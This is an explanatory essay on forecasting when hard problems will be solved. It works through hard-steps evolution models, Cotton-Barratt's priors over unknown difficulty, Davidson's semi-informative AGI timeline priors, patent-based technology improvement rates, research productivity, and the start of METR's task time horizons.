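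Animal intelligence is more direct evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they won't necessarily find clever octopuses too. Evolving an octopus's intelligence from that wormlike ancestor therefore probably wasn't extremely hard.

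In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily from there. There may instead be a hard step between an octopus or a chimpanzee and a human. Or the worm's nervous system may already have been a lucky design that was unusually easy to extend.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the Self-Sampling Assumption the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports the view that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Concluding that engineers could also produce it requires optimism about their problem-solving skills, which Shulman and Bostrom say needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument.

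Shulman and Bostrom discuss two objections to reading evolution's timetable this way. The first is that evolution may quickly reach a dead end. Nervous systems might evolve easily, but nearly always in a form that can't lead to human-level intelligence and that crowds out better forms. Human-level intelligence could then be very rare without the timing showing it. The second is that an asteroid might wipe out the organisms carrying an innovation, so that evolution has to repeat the step. The model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they think plausible rates of catastrophe make this a smaller problem than it first appears.

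The fossil dates may also differ from the dates of the steps. Hanson notes that large complex cells appear in the record at about the time oxygen came to dominate the atmosphere, after the iron in the oceans had slowly oxidized. The hard step could have happened much earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils.

The mathematician Aldous calls the whole theory highly speculative in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012). But he also gives a mathematical argument against the objection that the model includes only one path to intelligence when there may have been many.

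### When the conditions fail

Without a deadline, the time taken is a useful guide to difficulty. The 100-hour lock then takes longer to open than the 10-hour lock 91% of the time. But if we hear only about people who opened both within an hour, guessing that the slower lock was the harder one is barely more accurate than flipping a coin. A list of solved problems can have a deadline even if the people solving them had none, because it leaves out anything solved after it was compiled.

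Doing the steps in parallel raises the chance of success, but the time each step takes still doesn't show which is harder. Suppose two people each have an hour to open one of these locks. The chance that both succeed is about 1 in 1,000, twice the chance for one person opening the locks in order. In successful runs, each lock still takes about half an hour on average, whichever is harder.

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* contains a related objection, that Carter treated evolutionary steps as independent when each may depend on the one before. If five hard steps must happen in order, the chance of success is 120 times lower. But requiring an order doesn't change the expected finishing time among successes, which Carter's later paper gives as n/(n + 1) of the window for n hard steps.

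Durations are more informative when many people work on the same step. If a thousand people independently try combinations on the 100-hour lock, its expected time drops to six minutes, and for the 10-hour lock it drops to 36 seconds. Both locks are now easy to open within an hour, so we can tell from their durations which is harder. The total effort hasn't changed, but the deadline no longer cuts off most of the attempts.

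Recording failures also fixes this, even when the deadline stays. Suppose 10,000 people get an hour each with the 10-hour lock, and another 10,000 get an hour each with the 100-hour lock. About 950 people open the 10-hour lock and about 100 open the 100-hour lock, and in both groups those who succeed take about half an hour on average. But dividing each group's total hours, including those of the people who failed, by its number of successes gives 10 hours and 100 hours, the true expected times.

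Counting open conjectures along with solved ones helps for the same reason. For evolution, the failures missing from our data are habitable planets where intelligence never appeared. Carter suggests that better observations of planets around other stars may eventually show how rarely intelligence evolves.

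## Forecasting a problem whose difficulty is unknown

In the lock example, dividing total effort by the number of successes recovered the true difficulties. That doesn't work for a single unsolved problem, which has no successes to divide by. But a forecaster can estimate how likely each level of difficulty is, then work out how the failed attempts should change those odds. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt did this for research problems in general, and Tom Davidson did it for advanced AI.

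### An unknown threshold

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem stays entirely unsolved until people have put in D units of effort, when it is completely solved. D therefore measures difficulty as total effort. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and a machine superintelligence. He thought we didn't know D for these even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well.

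A simple way to express this ignorance is a log-uniform prior, a belief that gives each doubling of the possible difficulty the same probability. It needs a lower bound x, where success first becomes plausible, and an upper bound y, by which success is certain. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem will take between 10 and 100,000 person-years. That range spans four factors of ten, and the forecaster gives each a 25% chance. The first two end at 1,000 person-years, so the chance of success by then is log(100)/log(10,000), or 50%.

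After 1,000 person-years without a solution, the forecaster can rule out every threshold below 1,000 and spread all the probability over the remaining thresholds. The chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is then about 1/(z × ln(y/z)), where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1 in 4,600 with these numbers. The table shows the same calculation at four points.

| Person-years spent without success | Chance that the next person-year succeeds | Chance of success before total effort doubles |
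|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 30% |

As failures accumulate, the next person-year of work becomes less likely to succeed, but the next doubling of total effort becomes more likely to, because fewer doublings remain before the upper bound. A field with a fixed number of researchers takes longer to achieve each doubling, so its yearly chance of success falls for most of the range. If a field instead doubles its total effort every few years, its chance of success rises with each doubling.

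A forecaster who can't name an upper bound on the difficulty can use a Pareto distribution instead. Cotton-Barratt derives it by starting from a prior that favors no particular scale of difficulty, then ruling out difficulties below z, the effort already spent. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is α/z, where a larger α means an easier problem. The log-uniform formula also divides by z, so the two can agree closely at any one moment. With α = 0.22, the Pareto version also gives the next person-year about a 1 in 4,600 chance of success after 1,000 person-years. But its chance of success in the next doubling of effort stays at 14% however many doublings have failed, while the log-uniform chance rises toward certainty.

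Lipton contrasted a constant rate for conjectures with a rule of thumb, which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1 if we count years as effort. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can judge an upper bound more easily than α. When a commenter asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, Cotton-Barratt pointed to another article's theoretical case for it and cited no data.

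### Where the threshold model fails

Cotton-Barratt intends the model for one-off problems that we can't easily compare with others of known difficulty. He suggests using it only if D has at most about a 30% chance of falling in any given range from X to 10X. Proofreading a 100,000-word book fails that test, because we know roughly how long a page takes.

A problem can also be partly routine. If a job has an unknown part plus a repetitive part that takes 1,000 units, D must be above 1,000 and may well be close to it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, D can't be higher than that, and much of the probability is at exactly 100,000. In both cases, a doubling of effort near the known figure raises the chance of a solution much more than a doubling elsewhere.

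We may also know that a solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt says we can be nearly certain that an extra $100 spent today won't solve fusion today, whatever the formula gives. He thinks this matters little for decisions about funding fusion research, since funders care about the long-run effect of extra money. It matters more for forecasting the next few years.

The formulas also assume that the problem has a solution. Suppose the forecaster in the example thinks there is a 20% chance that it has none. After 1,000 failed person-years, that chance rises to 33%, and the chance of success in the next doubling is 10% instead of 15%.

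In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt applies the idea to whole research fields. If the difficulty of a field's problems varies by many factors of ten, each doubling of effort should produce about the same number of solutions. He cites US drug approvals, which have come at a roughly steady rate although research spending has grown exponentially. He admits that running out of easy drugs may not fully explain this. He also expects the pattern to break down at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

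### Laplace's rule

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson asks what someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much research and computing has gone into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI.

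Davidson starts with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at first every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed to produce AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

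Davidson rejects this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast that starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

The rule's estimate also depends on the length chosen for a trial, even when nothing about AI research changes. The chance of success within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

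### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the start date, before which failures count for nothing
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year
- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate

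With more virtual successes, each failure changes the estimate less. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(N + n/v) chance of success. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

When Davidson uses calendar years as trials, his central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 1956 and one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364. The chance of failing for another 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

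The next table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities. The middle column gives the chance of success that someone in 1956 would have assigned to the first 16 years, and the last column gives the chance for the 16 years after 2020.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, before any failure | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
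| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The forecast depends mostly on the assumed difficulty. Changing it from 1/100 to 1/1,000 cuts the final chance by a factor of six, while 64 years of failure lower the central estimate by less than one percentage point. Failure changes the forecast a lot only for people who initially expected AGI soon, since someone who expected it to take centuries isn't surprised that it has taken more than 64 years.

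Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive by 2036. In his framework, someone who puts the chance of AGI by then much below 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That person needs a reason for the expectation beyond the decades of failure.

The result is similar if we are unsure which first-trial probability is right. Suppose we start with equal weight on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 failures the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. The weight shifts toward greater difficulty, as it did in the pool of 200 easy and hard problems, but here the mixture represents the forecaster's uncertainty about a single problem.

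### Where the 1/300 comes from

To estimate the first-trial probability, Davidson compares AGI with four groups of past or present problems. He considers the most relevant group to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field sets out to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the selection effect described earlier applies, and he tries to allow for it. His cautious estimate for this group is a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate of that probability is 1/50.

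He drew upper limits of about 1/100 and 1/130 from two other groups. The first is the transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now. There are perhaps ten, and if each had a high chance of success, we should expect several per decade, which seems unrealistic. The second is inventions that transformed work and society, which have been very rare in history.

The last group is mathematical conjectures. Davidson used the AI Impacts data, with its half-life of 117 years, to estimate a chance of about 1/170 a year. He says this group has the best data of the four but is the least informative, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. On its own, 1/170 would give a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

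Even that conversion is approximate. In Davidson's model, the yearly chance of success falls with each failure, so a first-trial probability of 1/170 gives even odds of success within 169 years. Matching the 117-year half-life would have required a first-trial probability of about 1/118, which gives 8%. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

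Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability results in a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary of his report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. A first-trial probability of 4% would have raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to 15%.

### From 4% to 8%

Calendar years don't measure how much research is done, so Davidson repeated the calculation, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. He assumed that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At that rate, more trials fit into the same 16 years, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

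He also tried a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system so far. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036. The largest training run had cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and he considered costs of both $100 million and $100 billion for 2036. He combined several methods and got about 15%.

One of those methods uses a log-uniform prior, as Cotton-Barratt's model does. Its lower bound is the computing needed to run a human brain for two weeks, roughly 10²¹ operations. Its upper bound is all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Davidson reserves 20% of the probability for the case where even the upper bound isn't enough, so each of the 20 factors of ten between the bounds gets 4%.

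By 2020, AI developers had already passed 2.7 of those factors of ten without building AGI, which leaves 89% of the original probability. If the largest training run costs $100 million in 2036, computing will have grown by about 3.3 more factors of ten. These account for 13% of the original probability, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13/89, or 15%. With a $100 billion run, Davidson gets 29%.

His overall estimate puts 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts these weights to reflect that AGI has not yet been developed. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other assumptions he finds plausible give chances from 1% to 18%. The estimate, made in 2021, deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems had become and how fast they were improving. More recent forecasts that use such evidence generally give a higher chance.

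### What is a "first trial"?

A 1 in 300 chance of building AGI in the field's first year is hard to interpret, because researchers in 1956 had computers far weaker than a brain. Research also builds on earlier work, so each year isn't an independent attempt like a throw of a die.

Davidson replies that the first-trial probability is only a convenient way to state a belief about decades. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives even odds of success within 299 years, so a forecaster can choose it without having an opinion about the first year in particular.

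If we start by choosing the chance of success over a period of decades, the length of a trial doesn't affect the forecast. Suppose we think the chance of success in the first 20 years is 10%. The probability of success on the first trial must then be 1/181 if trials are yearly and 1/2,161 if they are monthly. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years. Laplace's rule gave different answers because it assigned 50% to the first trial whether the trial lasted a month or two years.

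The start date is arbitrary too. People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, and if we count every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But there was far less technological progress in an ancient year than in a year since 1956. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as only about 140 trials, and the central estimate drops from 4% to 3%.

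The model still makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year. Davidson addresses this problem with a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as before, so lowering the chance in the early decades raises it in the later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100.

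Adding requirements makes AGI more likely by 2036 in this model because the model holds the chance of success within 100 years fixed. Someone who thinks that 100 separate requirements make success within a century less likely should lower that chance first, and the increase may then disappear. The model also assumes only that at least one requirement was unmet in 2020. If we knew that many were unmet, the forecast would be lower.

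### Progress that the model leaves out

A more serious objection is that Davidson's person in isolation ignores the best evidence. The calendar-year version would count 2021 to 2025 as five more failures and lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, regardless of how much AI systems had improved in those years.

Davidson accepts that for some people, the most important evidence is how close we are to AGI and how fast we are approaching it. He doesn't think that leaving this evidence out always makes the estimated probability of AGI too low. For example, he considered his own near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI.

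He defends the estimate as a starting point that other evidence can change. Suppose we observe progress that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. This would raise an initial probability of 1% to 9%, 8% to 47%, and 18% to 69%. Evidence of this strength easily outweighs 64 years of failure, but two people who agree on the evidence can still reach very different probabilities because they started with different views of the problem's difficulty.

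It is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. An AI system that does well on a demanding test is ten times as likely in a world with AGI by 2036 as in a world without it only if results on such tests are a good indicator of the remaining difficulty. We can't use Davidson's framework to determine whether they are.

### Are most problems either very easy or very hard?

Both models spread probability fairly smoothly over many levels of difficulty. Some people object that most problems are either very easy or very hard. On this view, people solve a problem quickly if they have the right ideas, and otherwise won't solve it even in fifty years. We would then learn nearly as much from a few months of failure as from fifty years of it.

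Davidson's framework can represent this belief with a small number of virtual successes. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With one virtual success, 50 years of failure lower the next year's chance of success to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes, the same failures lower it to 1/600, because they rule out most of the very easy cases and leave the very hard ones.

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% with one virtual success and 2.0% with 0.1 virtual successes. So the finding that decades of failure matter little to the forecast depends partly on rejecting the view that AGI was bound to be either very easy or very hard. Davidson agrees that the larger change would be reasonable if we knew in advance that this view was right, but he thinks we don't.

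*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends nearly the opposite view. It defines a problem's tractability as the share we should expect to solve by doubling the resources, and takes 10% as typical. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. The essay argues that most solvable problems, even founding a colony on Mars, are easier than that.

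The log-uniform model makes this claim less surprising. Difficulty itself can vary by far more than a factor of 100, but the chance of success in the next doubling is as low as 1% only if the remaining range of possible difficulty covers about 30 factors of ten. Few people are that uncertain about a problem they believe has a solution.

The argument weakens when we know something about the problem's structure. One reply to the essay gives the example of a COVID vaccine, where raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. The essay itself makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and those that nobody knows how to approach.

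It also cites data on conjectures. If mathematicians prove a steady share of the open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, then each doubling of effort has about the same chance of success, which would fit a Pareto distribution.

The same data count against the extreme opposite view, that a problem left unsolved for a long time is hopeless. All 42 solved conjectures that Hisano and Sornette kept in their analysis had been open for at least 20 years. We can't infer from the list how common such late solutions are, because it undercounts quick ones.

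A discussion under the essay comes closer to the source of the disagreement. It is about how likely a high-school student is to solve a math problem in another 100 hours, after spending 100 hours on it without success. One side says the chance is probably more than 1%, since the student might find a trick. A commenter replies that less than 1% is reasonable if the student can't learn anything new, because 100 hours would probably exhaust every method the student knows.

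In a later reply, the writer kept going back and forth on whether to agree. The writer accepted a chance below 1% for some kinds of problem but not for others, depending partly on whether the student can learn new material. A problem that is hopeless with one set of tools may be manageable with another. The writer left open whether real research is more like the student who can learn new material or the one who can't, but suggested that an entire academic field is less likely to get stuck than a lone student.

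## How growing effort and complexity change the pace

Unlike a lone student, a research field can grow. The models in the previous section measure effort, so to predict a date, a forecaster must also know how quickly people put that effort in. If a field keeps adding researchers, a problem that would take a thousand years at today's pace may take only a few decades.

### From effort to a date

Suppose we know that a problem takes D units of effort in total. If people put in E units every year, they solve it after D/E years, so a problem that needs a hundred times as much effort takes a hundred times as long.

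Now suppose effort starts at E units a year and grows continuously at a rate g. After t years, people are putting in E × e^(gt) units a year, and the total so far is (E/g) × (e^(gt) − 1). They solve the problem when that total reaches D, which gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gD/E).

The table shows the years to a solution when E = 1. The growth rate of 0.043 is roughly the one Davidson used for American research in general, and 0.11 is roughly the one used for AI research.

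| Total effort needed (D) | Constant effort | g = 0.043 | g = 0.11 | g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 39 | 23 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 43 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 141 | 64 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 195 | 85 | 41 |

At g = 0.25, effort doubles every 2.8 years. The problem with D = 10 takes about 5 years to solve, and the one with D = 1,000 takes about 22. The harder problem is still solved later, but a hundredfold difference in difficulty makes the wait only about four times as long. People do most of the work near the end, including about half of the 1,000 units in the last 2.8 years.

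Growth in effort also narrows the range of solution dates when the difficulty is uncertain. The forecaster in the previous section had a log-uniform prior from 10 to 100,000 person-years. If the field starts with one researcher and grows at a rate of 0.25 per year, that forecaster should expect a solution between year 5 and year 41, with even odds by year 22. If the field stayed at one researcher, the range would be 10 to 100,000 years.

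The date then depends heavily on the growth rate, g. For the problem with D = 1,000, a tenfold error in the difficulty moves the date by about 9 years at g = 0.25. Lowering g from 0.25 to 0.11 delays the date by 21 years.

If effort grows at 0.25 for ten years and then stays level, the problem with D = 1,000 takes 88 years instead of 22, while the one with D = 10 still takes 5. Growth brings the solution dates closer together only for problems solved before it stops.

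The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If they duplicate each other's work, so that four times as many researchers get only twice as much done, useful effort grows half as fast. Solving the problem with D = 1,000 then takes 39 years.

### When an easier problem is solved later

If people always spread their effort equally over the unsolved problems in a set, they solve the easiest first. Cotton-Barratt gives an example of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 times as much effort as the easiest. In this example, people have solved the 16 easiest after 200 units of total effort and the 58 easiest after 1,000.

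Real researchers don't choose their problems that way. If they knew every problem's difficulty and benefit, they would do best to start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort. They would then tackle a problem ten times harder than another first if solving it brought more than ten times the benefit.

An easy problem can stay open indefinitely if nobody works on it. Suppose nobody attempts the problem with D = 10 for the first 30 years, and effort then starts at one unit a year and grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. People solve it in year 35, which is 13 years later than they solve the problem with D = 1,000.

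The forgotten Erdős problems that AI systems solved with well-known techniques were still open in 2019, when Huang proved the much-attempted sensitivity conjecture. They may have been harder when Erdős posed them, because some of the techniques may not have existed yet.

A method that works on several problems can also let people solve harder problems before an easier one. Imagine three related problems that would each take 300 units of effort alone, 290 to find a method that works for all three and 10 to apply it. A fourth, unrelated problem takes 200 units. If people put equal effort into all four, they find the method once each problem has received about 97 units, because the effort on the three related problems adds up to 290. They solve all three after about 107 units each, when they are only a little over halfway to solving the fourth.

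In 1837 Pierre Wantzel settled two problems from ancient Greek geometry with the same method. The problems were to double the volume of a cube and to divide any angle into three equal parts, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Wantzel translated the constructions into algebra and proved that both tasks are impossible, because a compass and ruler can't produce the lengths they require. Both problems had been open for about two thousand years, and we can't tell from their shared solution date which was harder. A third Greek problem, constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, needed a further idea. Ferdinand von Lindemann settled it in 1882, when he proved that π isn't the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

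General-purpose AI systems may have a similar effect on mathematics, since they can attempt hundreds of unrelated problems in the same month. So to predict the order in which problems will be solved, a forecaster needs to know who will work on each problem and which problems share a method, as well as how hard each one is.

### Technologies with many connected parts

Technologies that improve gradually make it easier to test whether difficulty slows progress, because people record their cost or performance year after year. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of such improvement.

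In their model, a technology consists of parts, and changing one part also changes the cost of d − 1 others. An inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and for the parts that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the group's total cost falls.

Suppose each part's possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its current cost is 0.1. If the part affects nothing else, a random new version has a 1 in 10 chance of costing less. If the inventor must replace two such parts together, the chance that their total cost falls is 1 in 50, and with three parts it is about 1 in 220. More connections make each attempt less likely to succeed, and the relative gap between these chances widens as the technology gets cheaper.

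Over many attempts, the cost becomes proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd), where γ measures how difficult it is to improve a single part. If γ = 1 and d = 1, cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts. If γ = 1 and d = 3, it takes a thousand times as many, and each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, which is close to the fall that studies of real technologies often report for each doubling of total production.

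Growing effort shrinks this difference just as it did for D. If the total number of attempts grows at a rate g, the cost falls at a rate of g/(γd) a year. At g = 0.25, cutting the cost to a tenth takes about 9 years with d = 1 and 28 years with d = 3, so a hundredfold difference in attempts becomes a threefold difference in time. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that a law tying cost to total production is equivalent to one tying it to time, as long as total production grows exponentially.

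When some parts of a design have more connections than others, the slowest part to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design with one such bottleneck. Its cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, at different times in different runs. So even someone who knew exactly how complex a design was could badly misjudge when it would reach a given cost.

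In principle, engineers could measure d in advance. They already draw up design structure matrices, tables that show which parts affect which others. But γ is hard to measure separately, and it depends partly on how good the inventors are. The model also leaves out that real inventors learn from earlier attempts instead of trying things at random, and that they often improve a design by changing how its parts connect. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing design matrices with the cost histories of real technologies, but didn't do it.

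Basnet and Magee (2017) did a version of it in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They could find a design matrix for only one technology whose improvement rate was known, so they looked for signs of interaction in patents instead. After reading 60 patents, they chose six words or word stems that often appear when an inventor describes one part interfering with another, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They counted these words in the 100 or so most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies.

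Patents on aircraft, power transmission and flywheels used the words most often, and those on CT scanners, superconductors and MRI used them least. The 27 technologies had improved in performance by 3% to 65% a year. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 77 years for the slowest technology and three and a half years for the fastest.

Technologies whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster. The improvement rate had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. In 20 random groups of 14 technologies each, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

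This is decent evidence that complexity slows improvement, but word counts are a crude measure of complexity. Patents in mechanical fields may use words like "prevent" more often for reasons of style. Basnet and Magee also had to drop genome sequencing because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. And a forecaster couldn't have used the same measure at the start, since nobody knows which patents will be most cited until years after they appear.

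Basnet and Magee cite a comparison by Daniel Whitney that gives a better reason to think people can judge complexity early. Whitney compares computer chips with machines such as jet engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. An engine's parts have to pass large amounts of power to one another, which creates heat, vibration and other side effects that designers must control. Much of this follows from physics, so engineers can know it before a technology has any record of improvement.

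### Predicting improvement from patents

In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) looked for other patent data that could predict how fast a technology improves. They compared ten measures across 28 technologies. The best predictor was the average number of citations a technology's patents receive within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate.

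They also tested whether technologies with more patents improve faster, using the number of patents as a stand-in for research effort. The correlation was 0.33, too weak to rule out chance. Effort could still matter, because in the model of McNerney and colleagues the yearly rate of improvement depends on how fast effort grows, not on how much there is. A large field that has stopped growing could therefore improve more slowly than a small one that is expanding.

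Another finding is harder to reconcile with the model. Singh and colleagues report that an earlier study found steady exponential improvement even in technologies whose patent counts did not grow exponentially. They take this as a sign that the long-run trend doesn't depend on effort. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and a field's spending or computing could grow even if its patent count did not.

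Later work from the same group replaced early citations with centrality, a measure of how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) chose this measure because it best predicted later improvement from past data. Across 30 technologies, centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate.

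Singh and colleagues then applied this method to 1,757 groups of patents, which cover 97% of the American patents they studied. Their estimates of annual improvement range from 1.9%, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. These are predictions based on the 30 measured technologies, and the highest are far above 65% a year, the fastest improvement Benson and Magee measured.

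These patent measures are the most useful ones here for forecasting. Benson and Magee's two best ones gave similar correlations when they used only patents from up to 12 years earlier. But neither early citations nor centrality measures difficulty, so a forecaster can use them to predict a technology's pace without learning whether it is slow because it is hard. A technology's patents may be central because it can borrow from many other fast-moving fields, and Benson and Magee warn against concluding that citations cause the improvement.

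### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured difficulty more directly, by dividing the rate of improvement by the effective number of researchers. They found that this ratio, called research productivity, is falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

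If the increase in researchers took about 45 years and chip density doubled every two years, each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. The doublings still came at regular intervals because the industry kept hiring, so their dates alone don't show that chips became harder to improve after the 1970s.

Forecasters can't use this measure to calculate how hard the next doubling will be, because it requires knowing how many researchers the doubling took. They can only extend the trend. The measure also isn't a separate test of whether difficulty slows progress, since Bloom and colleagues calculate difficulty from the rate of progress itself.

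Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if we measure progress in percentages, but asks why that should be the standard. Suppose one doubling takes a chip from 1,000 transistors to 2,000, and a later one goes from a billion to 2 billion. If the later doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much percentage growth but adds about 55,000 times as many transistors. Percentage growth is still the natural measure for judging whether an exponential trend will continue.

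The blog Nintil suggests that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen partly because some companies became worse at research, not because ideas became harder to find. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which companies to count, and the drop is much larger when Intel dominates the data. However, they used an estimate from the middle of the range as their main result, and Nintil agrees that in physics the easy discoveries probably did come first.

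### Why a first solution is different

All of these studies concern technologies that already worked. The model of McNerney and colleagues starts with a complete design that has a cost. Singh and colleagues estimate a rate only for technologies with at least 100 patents. The falling cost of aircraft could be plotted only after someone had built one.

For *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Benson and Magee searched articles, magazines and industry reports for long series of performance measurements, and used as many technologies as they could find. People rarely keep such records for a technology that never worked or that they soon abandoned. The data therefore show how fast successful technologies improve, but not how long people typically wait for a technology to become possible.

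Forecasters also have less evidence for predicting a first solution than for predicting gradual improvement. When a battery gets 5% cheaper, they can see the progress and extrapolate from it. In the threshold model, a problem counts as unsolved until the solution is complete, so its status doesn't show whether the work is 99% done or hasn't started.

A problem's difficulty and the time it takes to solve are related when the first solution requires a steadily improving technology to reach a certain level. An electric aircraft, for example, needs batteries that store enough energy for their weight. If we know the required level and the rate of improvement, we can estimate a date, much as forecasters do when they extend the doubling of AI time horizons. But the required level is often the least certain number. If it could be off by a factor of ten, the date could be off by 23 years for a technology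 that improves at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and by about 5 years for one that improves at 50%.

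## Human working time as a measure of difficulty for AI

Forecasters can predict when AI models will be able to do a task by estimating how long the task takes a skilled person, then how soon AI models will manage tasks of that length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplies most of the data. The method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI and the length of task that AI can manage grows at a steady rate. Both assumptions hold fairly well for METR's software tasks, but the evidence from other kinds of work is much weaker.

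### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model should succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The model may finish them much faster or slower than the expert.

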